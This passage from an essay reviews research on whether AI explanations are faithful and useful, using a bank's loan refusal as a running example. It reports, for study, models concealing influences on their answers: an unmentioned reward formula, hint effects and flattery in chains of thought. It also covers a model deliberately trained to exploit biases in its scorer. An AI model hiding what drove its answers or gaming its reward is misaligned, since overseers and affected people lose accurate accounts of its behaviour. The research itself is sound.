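Results from 2026 show that the problem persists, at least in some settings. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether removing the hint would change its answer. They chose the questions so that removing the hint would change the answer in about half of the cases, but the model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. They asked about the hint directly, rather than checking whether the model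 mentioned it in a chain of thought.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, saw something similar in a far more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They asked it for a random odd number but put a formula in its instructions that assigned a reward to even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to recur through Anthropic's public interface, so the experiment is evidence that such omissions happen but does not show how often.

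Researchers have also cut chains of thought short or inserted errors into them, and the answer often stayed the same. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, conclude from this that the answer did not depend on the written steps. This does not follow, because a model that could have reached the answer another way may still have followed the written steps when they were left intact.

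Tests of faithfulness can disagree because each relies on an assumption about how the model works. Removing part of the input works best as a test if every part contributes independently. Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone with a low income or heavy debts, and an applicant has both. Blanking out the income doesn't change the decision, because the debts still lead to a refusal, so a true statement that income counted would fail the test. The result also depends on what the tester puts in the blank, since a model may treat an empty income field as an income of zero. Researchers face the same choice inside a network, where they can disable a neuron by setting its value to zero or by giving it a value from another input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports one study in which these two methods disagreed completely about the same neurons.

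Jacovi and Goldberg identify two more assumptions. Some tests assume that models with the same outputs reason in the same way, so a method fails if it explains two such models differently. But two models might agree on every application even though one uses income and the other uses a postcode that correlates with it, and an accurate method should then explain them differently. Other tests assume that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs, which may not be true near a threshold. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, because explanations leave out part of the computation by design. They would prefer researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of input instead of collecting counterexamples.

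### True explanations that do not help

Even perfect tests of faithfulness would not determine which explanation to aim for, because many explanations of one decision can be true. The most complete explanation of a neural network's output lists every multiplication and addition that produced it. For a large network, that list would be accurate but billions of lines long, and the applicant would learn nothing from it.

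A short explanation can also be true but useless. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examined systems in which one component selects some words of a text and another makes a prediction from those words alone. The selected words are therefore certainly what the second component used. But the first component may already have determined the answer and may encode it in its selection, for instance by selecting the start of a text for one answer and the end for the other. Readers would assume that the meaning of the words mattered, when only their position did. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation.

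Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether this could happen in practice by training a separate classifier to predict a system's decisions from the positions of the highlights, without the words. For one system that judged film reviews, the classifier was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They acknowledge that this does not prove the system used such a code, but nothing in its training prevented it.

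*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes criteria for choosing among explanations in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside neural networks. A valid explanation must be about the network itself, refer to things that exist in it, trace a continuous chain of causes and make predictions that could turn out false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi then choose among valid explanations by what philosophers of science call explanatory virtues, properties that make a theory more likely to be true. They consider simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary the most important.

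An explanation is hard to vary if nobody can tweak it without making it worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this with a score for an explanation E:

score(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

P(data | E) is the probability that E gives to the model's observed behavior, and k(E) measures how complex E is. E is hard to vary if no small edit to it raises the score. For example, E might be that the bank's model refuses loans of this size to people who earn less than $3,000. Adding "except on Tuesdays" makes E more complex without improving the fit, so the score falls. Changing $3,000 to $2,500 keeps E just as simple but makes it fit the model's decisions less well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that cover many cases together, so a single threshold that accounts for a thousand refusals is better than a thousand separate explanations, even if each fits its own case.

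Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four methods against these criteria and found one, compact proofs, especially promising. In this method, a researcher turns an explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. The better the explanation, the closer this minimum is to the true accuracy and the less computation it takes. The complete list of operations corresponds to running the model on every possible input, which gives a tight guarantee but takes an enormous amount of computation. The method therefore makes precise how such a list can be true but still a bad explanation. When they wrote, nobody knew how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

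These criteria rule out many explanations, but they do not identify a single best one. Accuracy and simplicity often conflict, and the framework has no rule for weighing them against each other. Simplicity can mean positing few things, having a short description or being the output of a short program, and these measures can rank the same explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count usefulness for a practical task as one form of success on new data, but they leave open whose task it should be, and an engineer at the bank would choose a different task from the applicant.

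### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network contains a single mechanism for each behaviour that a careful enough search would find. They used networks so small that they could list and check every candidate explanation. One of the networks computed "exclusive or", a logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

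Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. First, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, and tried to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps. Second, they started from a candidate algorithm and looked for neurons that responded to interventions as the algorithm's steps would. Both searches found several incompatible explanations with perfect scores. The first found many circuits that made no errors, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. The second found more than one algorithm that matched the network perfectly, and the same algorithm could match it in several places.

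The same problem appears in language models, though researchers disagree about how much it matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports many different circuits for the same task in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But the circuits were interchangeable, so a researcher who found only one would not be badly misled about what the model does. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* adds that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less so when it is confident.

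Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a more worrying result by varying the analysis. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would document a system in the same way. Mahale tested this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Mahale ran a published circuit-finding toolkit under 15,840 combinations of settings, all of which other researchers had used, and then applied a fixed rule to convert each circuit into a short statement about the model.

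Only 7,561 of the combinations produced a statement. Two statements picked at random differed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the network's early layers, and the next most common to its late layers. Holding constant the measure that the toolkit used to score circuits reduced disagreement more than holding any other setting constant, but 59.4% of pairs still differed. Mahale also wrote statements for people affected by a decision. Even the simplest, which had only two possible versions, differed for 39.5% of pairs.

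The study covers one small model and one task. Its circuits were not arbitrary, since circuits of a given size agreed more often than random ones did. But unlike the circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they did not do the same job. This may be because one study varied the input and the other varied the method of analysis. If so, analysts could largely avoid the problem by agreeing on a method, but they would still need a reason to choose it over the others.

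Méloux and colleagues consider dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique and asking only that it let people predict or control the model. That may be enough for an engineer, but it makes faithfulness harder to use as a target, because a system scored against a single reference explanation could score lower for giving a different one that is equally true.

### Targets taken from the model itself

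Researchers have still found ways to train for faithfulness without asking people to write the answers. The most direct is to measure what happens in a model and train it to report the measurement. In the hint experiment, Li and colleagues recorded the model's answer to a question with and without the hint. They used a fixed template to state whether the answer changed and what it changed to, then trained a copy of the model to produce this statement when asked about the hint.

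They did the same for the model's internal states. While the model was completing "Paris is the capital of", they replaced part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a sentence about Rome and recorded whether the next word changed from "France" to, say, "Italy". The table shows how often the explanations exactly matched the measurements with Qwen3-8B as the model under study.

| Explaining model | Effect of removing a hint | Effect of replacing an internal state |
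|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Training greatly improved the models' explanations, and a model learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings. But another of their experiments suggests that the advantage may come from having similar internals rather than from anything like self-knowledge. They trained several models to describe which texts activate particular patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B did this better than a model almost nine times its size, but its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, did about as well.

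This kind of target suits the loan example well. The bank could rerun thousands of applications with one field changed, and train a language model to state what would have happened. Each statement would be right or wrong regardless of its style. But the language model learns to answer only the questions somebody chose to measure, and it inherits any errors in the measurements. Li and colleagues say that where the stakes are high, people must always check such accounts with more rigorous methods.

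Doi and colleagues built reference explanations from the word that most affects a model's answer. They hid each word of a text in turn and calculated

influence of a word = P(answer | full text) − P(answer | text with that word hidden)

In the sentence "I hate waking up early", hiding "hate" might lower the probability of the answer "negative" more than hiding any other word. The method uses this word to build three reference explanations. One names the word, another repeats the sentence with the word hidden, and the third repeats the sentence with the word replaced by one that should reverse the answer, such as "love". Doi and colleagues trained two sizes of Tulu-2, an open language model, on 50,000 examples of one explanation style at a time. They then edited new texts according to the models' explanations and counted how often the answer changed.

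On social media posts, training raised the larger model's success rate from 14% to about 26% when it named a word and from 30% to about 60% when it rewrote the sentence. Training on one style often improved the others too, but a few settings got worse. For example, on the premise-and-hypothesis task that Camburu and colleagues had used, the larger model's rewritten sentences reversed the answer 24% of the time before training and 19% afterwards.

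The references were also weak. When Doi and colleagues hid the most influential word in each of 1,000 posts, the answer changed in only about a third of cases, presumably because most answers depend on several words together. The training examples and the test both rely on hiding or replacing words, so some of the improvement may come from learning to pass this particular test. Doi and colleagues checked this and found that a model trained on posts full of words like "hate" and "love" picked out names such as "Iraq" and "Google" on news topics. This suggests that the model had learned more than a fixed list of words, but not that its explanations would pass a different kind of test.

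Natural-language autoencoders need neither a reference explanation nor a prior decision about what to measure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed them at Anthropic, start from an activation, a long list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one point in a text. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives the activation and writes a description of it in English. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor come close, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of them. The measure of success is

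fraction of variance explained = 1 − (mean squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (mean squared distance of the activations from their average)

A score of 0 means doing no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 is perfect. Untrained verbalisers wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8. Translating the descriptions into French or paraphrasing them lowered the scores only slightly, so the two copies were probably not communicating in a hidden code.

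The descriptions have helped engineers find faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned "Russian" long before the model wrote any. This led the engineers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. In a separate test, AI agents had to work out why a model behaved oddly. Its developers had trained it to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with a natural-language autoencoder could find this cause without seeing the training data, but agents with earlier tools had not done so reliably.

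But the descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model was reading, and the rate of false statements stayed roughly constant throughout training. Deleting true statements damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether any individual statement was true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming any findings by other methods.

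Šekrst and Geld object to the score itself because it rewards a description for identifying an activation, which a description can do without explaining anything. They give the example of a model that must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first shows how Texas came into the computation. A description could also be false about what an activation does and still score well if its wording led the reconstructor to the right numbers. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early result that fits this objection. Descriptions from a similar system picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet much simpler tools were better at classifying the same activations.

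Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have evidence beyond the score. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt the activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's internal state. About half the time, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal link, but deny that this establishes whether the state is a plan, a belief or something else. They also point out that independent checks are hardest to find for the behaviour people most want to detect, such as hidden aims.

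The objection seems right about the score, but the method is still useful as a source of hypotheses. A false description does little harm to an engineer who can check it, but the applicant has no way to do so. A letter based on such a description could therefore be fluent and false, which is what the demand for faithfulness was meant to prevent.

### Readable models and useful simplifications

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining unreadable models and use readable ones instead, such as scorecards or short lists of rules. A post-hoc explanation cannot match a complicated model in every case, because one that did would amount to the model itself, and nobody would need the original. It must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the recipient can't tell which. Rudin also disputes that readable models are generally less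 accurate when the data consist of meaningful fields such as income and debts. A bank that used a scorecard could send the applicant the lines that led to the refusal.

Jacovi and Goldberg reply that readability by design is only a claim until somebody has tested it. Many language-processing systems contain an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight, and researchers took these weights for a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness. Systems that select words before making a prediction are also a reason for caution. This reply is weak against a short scorecard, which anyone can work through by hand. A more serious limit is that no known scorecard can hold a conversation or summarise a contract, so Rudin's proposal offers little help with language models. For loans, a bank seems to gain little from an unreadable model unless it predicts repayment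 much better. Even a scorecard would share the weakness of MYCIN's rules, which left out the reasons behind them.

Others accept that post-hoc explanations are partly false but deny that this makes them bad. Scientists often explain things with deliberate simplifications, which philosophers call idealisations. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, but it still explains why the pressure in a sealed container rises with the temperature, because the size and attraction of the molecules usually make little difference. Similarly, the bank could write that its model refuses people who earn less than $3,000. This is not strictly true, since someone asking for a smaller loan might be accepted on $2,950, but it captures what mattered in this case. Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to measure degrees of faithfulness allows for such explanations.

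However, like the rule that Meske and colleagues propose, the comparison with science permits omissions but no invented reasons. Physicists also know roughly when the gas law fails, for example at very high pressure, but a bank may not know for which applicants its simplified explanation is wrong. It could find out by rerunning the model on many similar applications, and then add to the letter that the $3,000 limit applies to loans of this size and to people with similar debts. The applicant would then know not to rely on that figure when asking for a smaller loan.

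## The view that an explanation should let its reader predict the model

On this view, a good explanation lets its reader work out what the model would do with other inputs. Suppose the bank tells a rejected applicant that income decided the case and job history played no part. The applicant can then predict that the model would still refuse the same application with ten more years in the job, and anyone with access to the model can check by running that application. Predictions like this are easier to check than faithfulness. Tests of faithfulness rest on assumptions because nobody can look up the true cause of a neural network's decision.

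The bank should therefore tell the applicant something like "For a loan of this size, with debts like yours, the model accepts applicants with incomes of $3,000 a month or more. It does not use job history." The applicant can then predict the outcome at an income of $2,900 or $3,100, or after a change of employer. The reason "your overall financial profile" might be true, but it would not help the applicant predict anything.

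### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

Simulatability is how well someone who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs. In the usual test, a predictor sees an input and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to a counterfactual input. The predictor can be a person or another language model. Some predictions are easy without an explanation, since a model that refused the applicant at $2,800 will almost certainly refuse at $1,000. Researchers therefore have the predictor answer both with and without the explanation, and credit the explanation only with the improvement.

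Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this improvement by the largest improvement that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If applicants get 70% of their predictions right without the letter and 79% right with it, the normalised gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the letter removed 30% of the errors. A letter that raised accuracy from 90% to 93% would get the same score. A score of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative score means readers would have done better without it.

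Mayne and colleagues think this test will stay useful longer than tests that plant hints in questions, because newer models increasingly ignore the hints. A model that assesses patients or borrowers must always respond to some changes in their details, so there will always be something to predict.

### Eighteen models explain themselves

Mayne and colleagues applied the measure to 18 language models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Six of their seven datasets were tables of records, which they turned into short descriptions. The models judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon quit or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The seventh dataset contained moral dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. Each model answered and explained its answer, and five other language models tried to predict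 its answer to a related input.

The researchers took 1,000 pairs of inputs from each of seven datasets. For the tables, they used real records that differed from the original in at most two fields as counterfactual inputs, because invented records can be impossible. When they tried an earlier method that changes one detail at a time, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40.

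Self-explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, with normalised gains from 11% to 37%. The table shows five of them.

| Model giving the explanations | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
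| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest, so explanations do not simply become more predictive as models become more capable. For the Qwen models, the short explanation written for the user led to better predictions than the chain of thought, even though the chain of thought was on average more than five times as long.

The averages combine subjects with very different gains. The gain was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions less accurate. Gemma 3 12B's gain there was −30.4%.

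Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, most often with the smallest models. The count probably includes some cases that the predictors would have got wrong anyway, but one dilemma shows how an explanation can mislead. A car would kill four men if it continued straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. Anyone who had believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight on. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in the same dilemma.

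Hidden prejudice does not seem to explain most of the failures. In the income task, explanations were more likely to mislead when the person's education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the models struggled to put complicated criteria into words. There were exceptions. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out race and marital status, although changing them changed its answer. The models were not simply too erratic to predict, either. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 78%, compared with 36% for the explanations.

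### Odd behaviour in real conversations

A chatbot's behaviour in a conversation can have any number of possible causes, whereas a decision based on a record with a dozen fields has only a few. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system for finding such causes by experiment. It first collects 30 answers from a model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations. A second language model reads the answers, picks out unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question to detect it. An AI agent then edits the prompt in five to 15 ways, collects new answers each time and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Finally, a language model judges how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Each investigation costs one or two dollars.

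In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With 10 and 2 it returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The agent suspected that the names "max" and "min" caused the error. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers with the original names, and in one of 30 after the agent renamed them "a" and "b". With "upper" and "lower", it made the mistake about 57% of the time. Removing the rest of the code made little difference, which ruled out the surrounding code as the cause.

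CHIVE also found causes that a chain of thought omitted. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list. When the agent moved it to the end, Qwen3-8B chose it in only four of 30 answers.

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results of the edits as correct answers, not the agent's written explanations, because many of those explanations probably miss something. A predictor reads the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates how likely the edit is to change the behaviour substantially. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 from the conversation alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

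The researchers then gave it one of three tools that read activations: a natural-language autoencoder, an activation oracle (which answers questions about an activation), or a sparse autoencoder (which breaks an activation down into labelled features). None of the tools helped, and its scores with them were between 0.808 and 0.812. Two other leading models did not benefit either, and the score of one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

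The tools usually picked up both the detail that an edit would change and the behaviour itself, but almost never the connection between them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly linked cause and effect in only 0.6% of the cases where there was a link. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streaming channel that the user had not named, and it copied the name "xqc" from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is a famous streamer, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

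Activation-reading tools can still be useful despite this result, and have helped investigators find quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. In those cases, the tools often reveal a topic that does not appear in the prompt. With ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually in the prompt already, and it is difficult to tell which part mattered. Karvonen and colleagues also barred the predictors from changing the model's internal state, since that would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict.

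Self-explanations did not do well on these cases either. Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models why they had behaved as they did and showed the replies to five predictors, but the replies did not help. After the models were trained on CHIVE's explanations, their replies helped the weakest predictors but misled the strongest. The models confidently named specific edits that they said would change the behaviour, and were often wrong. Strong predictors had more accuracy to lose by believing these claims, because they could already predict well from the conversation.

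This seems to conflict with the gains that Mayne and colleagues found, but they had models explain routine judgements about records with a few named fields, while the other study covered surprising behaviour. A loan application is much closer to the routine case. Even so, an applicant is most likely to demand an explanation when a decision looks strange, which is when self-explanations seem least reliable.

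### Human readers

Most of these predictors were language models, but the reader of a refusal letter is a person. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both kinds of predictor in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. They used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and created seven sets of follow-up questions. Language models wrote three sets freely. For the other four, Hong and Roth replaced a key term, changed a word such as "all" to "some", added background facts or reversed an assumption in the question.

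With explanations, the weaker of the two language models used as predictors improved by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger by about 15. But when 28 people tried to predict GPT-4's answers, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The improvement in accuracy amounts to 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time, because the explanations always came in the second round.

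Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations help both people and language models. For people, their figures support this only weakly, and the worrying gap between accuracy and confidence outweighs the small gain. The participants' comments suggest how this gap arises. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, but people sometimes relied on a convincing detail that had no bearing on the answer. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one participant assumed that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

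The study also casts doubt on using language models in place of human readers. The language model's yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, and coin tosses would match half the time. A bank that tuned its letters until a language model could use them to predict the bank's model might therefore produce letters that don't help applicants.

### Training without a fixed answer key

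Crowdsourced explanations like those in e-SNLI give reasons why an answer is right, so they can serve as an answer key for any number of systems. Explanations that have to predict a model can't share a key in this way, because the right explanation depends on the model. Suppose the bank retrains its model on this year's loans and the threshold moves from $3,000 to $3,200. The old letter is now wrong, even though the application and the refusal haven't changed. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. A word that changes one model's answer may have no effect on another's, so they had to build separate training data for each model.

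They inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. One of their examples asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If the model says "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when Jordan "secretly" stayed late, a faithful explanation should mention that word. The reward for an explanation is

reward = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion exactly when the insertion changed the answer, and 0 otherwise

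The insertion changed the answer in half of the examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would earn only 0.5 on average. Cheah and colleagues trained two models with about 8 billion parameters. The correlation between mentioning an inserted word and being influenced by it reached 0.54 for one and 0.40 for the other, where 1 is perfect.

The researchers also found that a model can learn to detect an influence without learning to disclose it. They trained other copies only to answer yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed their answer. These copies became much better at this, but when they had to explain their answers in words, they often still wrote that the insertion had made no difference.

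In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a chain of thought directly for making the model predictable. They plant a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. Another language model reads the chain of thought and predicts what the answer would have been without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning to admit the cue's influence, and training then favours the version that led to a correct prediction over the one that did not.

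In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband had been saving, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model's answer agreed with her, and its reasoning did not mention her opinion. After training, the reasoning included a judgment that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and a plan to adjust the response to match her view, and the answer stayed the same. Training made the reasoning more open about the flattery but did not remove it. Hase and Potts intended this result because they wanted to reward accurate reports of what influenced the answer, whether or not the influence was a good reason for it.

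To measure success, they combine two rates:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

Training raised this score by about 35 points. On the premise-and-hypothesis task, the share of influenced answers that the reader detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The method worked much less well for cues against an answer, such as a note marking it incorrect, where the score rose only from 53% to 57%.

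For more varied follow-up questions, prediction accuracy improved by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, even this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to guess, not from more informative reasoning. Prediction accuracy is therefore a risky training target, because a model can also raise it by becoming simpler. For example, a bank's model that refused every applicant would be perfectly predictable. Comparing predictions made with and without the explanation reveals this problem, because a simpler model makes both more accurate.

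Training also changes the model that the explanations describe. Cheah and colleagues recorded the effects of their insertions only once, before training, and acknowledge that some of the records may have been out of date by the end. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) suggests that explanations can stay accurate even if some records are out of date. The researchers kept updating the training labels for Qwen3-8B but deliberately made some of them wrong. When at least 70% of the labels matched the model's current behaviour, its explanations followed its behaviour as it changed, but at 60% or less they became inaccurate. A bank that keeps retraining its model would have to keep checking that most of its training examples still hold.

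### Whether models know themselves better than outsiders do

People usually assume that they know their own minds in a way others cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you feel in yourself but can only infer in others from what they do or say. Philosophers call this privileged access. If language models have it, a model's self-explanation could contain information that no outside observer could provide.

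The evidence is mixed. In an experiment by Binder and colleagues, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model predicted its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Li and colleagues' training experiment with hints also found an advantage for self-explanation. But *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model's correct report about itself proves little unless the model does better than another model with the same external information. The researchers asked models to judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Other models could judge it just as well from the prompt and the text.

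Mayne and colleagues tested for privileged access by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations led to better predictions in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. The substitutes still provided about nine tenths of the benefit, so most of what helped the predictors was available from any capable model that had reached the same answer.

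Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage for models predicting their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of prompt edits, each on about 24,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then trained each on the same number of examples of the other's behaviour, and it predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Li and colleagues had found an advantage with the same two models. Karvonen and colleagues are not sure why the results differ, but they suggest that in a more varied task, both models may need far more examples before any advantage from inside knowledge can appear.

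Karvonen and colleagues may have reached a different result from Mayne and colleagues because their outsider knew more. In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, the substitute explanation came from a model that was explaining its own answer and had no record of how the other model behaved. In the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, the outsider had studied thousands of examples. A model's explanation of itself may well be better than one from an outsider unfamiliar with its behaviour, but no better than one from an outsider that has studied it closely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

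This dispute matters little for the loan. A model that scores application forms cannot describe itself, so the bank needs a separate program to write the letter, and that program can analyze as many of the model's decisions as the bank allows. The dispute matters more for questions that no outside test can settle, because a self-explanation would be worth having there only if it drew on inside knowledge.

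### The choice of changed inputs

A score for prediction also depends on which predictions the tester asks for. Hase and Potts improved results by 35 points with planted cues but by only two with general follow-up questions. A model trained on one kind did not improve on the other. In Hong and Roth's human study, the average change ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of six, depending on how they had altered the questions.

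Test inputs can be too close to the original or too far from it. If only one detail changes at a time, the test cannot show whether an explanation captures how several details work together. If too much changes, the predictor needs to know things that the explanation wasn't meant to cover. Mayne and colleagues give an example from earlier research in which a model explains its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. Predicting whether the model would say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill requires knowing how heavy it would say a dollar bill is. Mayne and colleagues also found that the gain shrank as they allowed more fields to differ. An explanation may therefore help a loan applicant less if they apply again in two years with a different income, different debts and a different loan in mind.

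Hong and Roth propose favoring the kinds of questions on which explanations help most, because these give a more informative test. But this would also select the questions that make explanations look best. A bank could do this deliberately by testing its letters only on changes to job history. "We ignore job history" would then get a perfect score, even though the applicant would learn nothing about income. It would be fairer to test changes that applicants are likely to make, such as earning a little more, paying off a debt or asking for a smaller loan.

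Even a good set of tests gives only an average score, which Mayne and colleagues warn may not be enough where safety is critical. A type of letter that improves most applicants' predictions can still badly mislead some of them, and the score does not identify which ones.

### Prediction without understanding

Anyone who knows MYCIN's tetracycline rule can predict what the program will do without knowing the reason for the rule, and the same is true of the bank's $3,000 threshold. Being able to predict a model seems to be a useful part of understanding it, but not the whole.

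An explanation can also lead to good predictions while naming the wrong cause. If the letter cites income but the model relies on a correlated postcode, the reader will still predict most decisions correctly, but not those for someone who gets a raise and doesn't move. Testing with counterfactual inputs would expose the mistake only if the tester thought to include such a person.

A true explanation can also score nothing if its reader could already predict the model. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised the accuracy of one of the weaker predictors, Qwen3-32B, by 11.9 points, but that of the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash, by only 4.8. Similarly, the letter about the $3,000 threshold would score well with the applicant but poorly with a loan officer who had seen hundreds of refusals. The score therefore depends on both the explanation and the reader, so a bank would have to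 say whose predictions it wants to improve.

A more practical objection is that nobody needs to predict a model they can run. The bank could let applicants enter different incomes into a calculator on its website. For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues concede that doing well on their test is not useful in itself. They defend the test as practice for questions that editing a prompt cannot settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. If a method fails where people can check the answer, they have little reason to trust it where they cannot. Success is harder to interpret, because a method might work for simple causes in a prompt but not for hidden motives.

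For the loan, the calculator would be a serious alternative to the letter. But an applicant would still have to know which figures to change, because income, debts, loan amount and other fields soon produce too many combinations to try. An explanation of which fields matter makes the calculator much more useful, and the applicant can use the calculator to check the explanation. Neither shows whether the model was right to refuse, so a loan officer who could predict all of the model's answers would still not know which refusals to overrule.

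## The view that an explanation should improve the reader's decision

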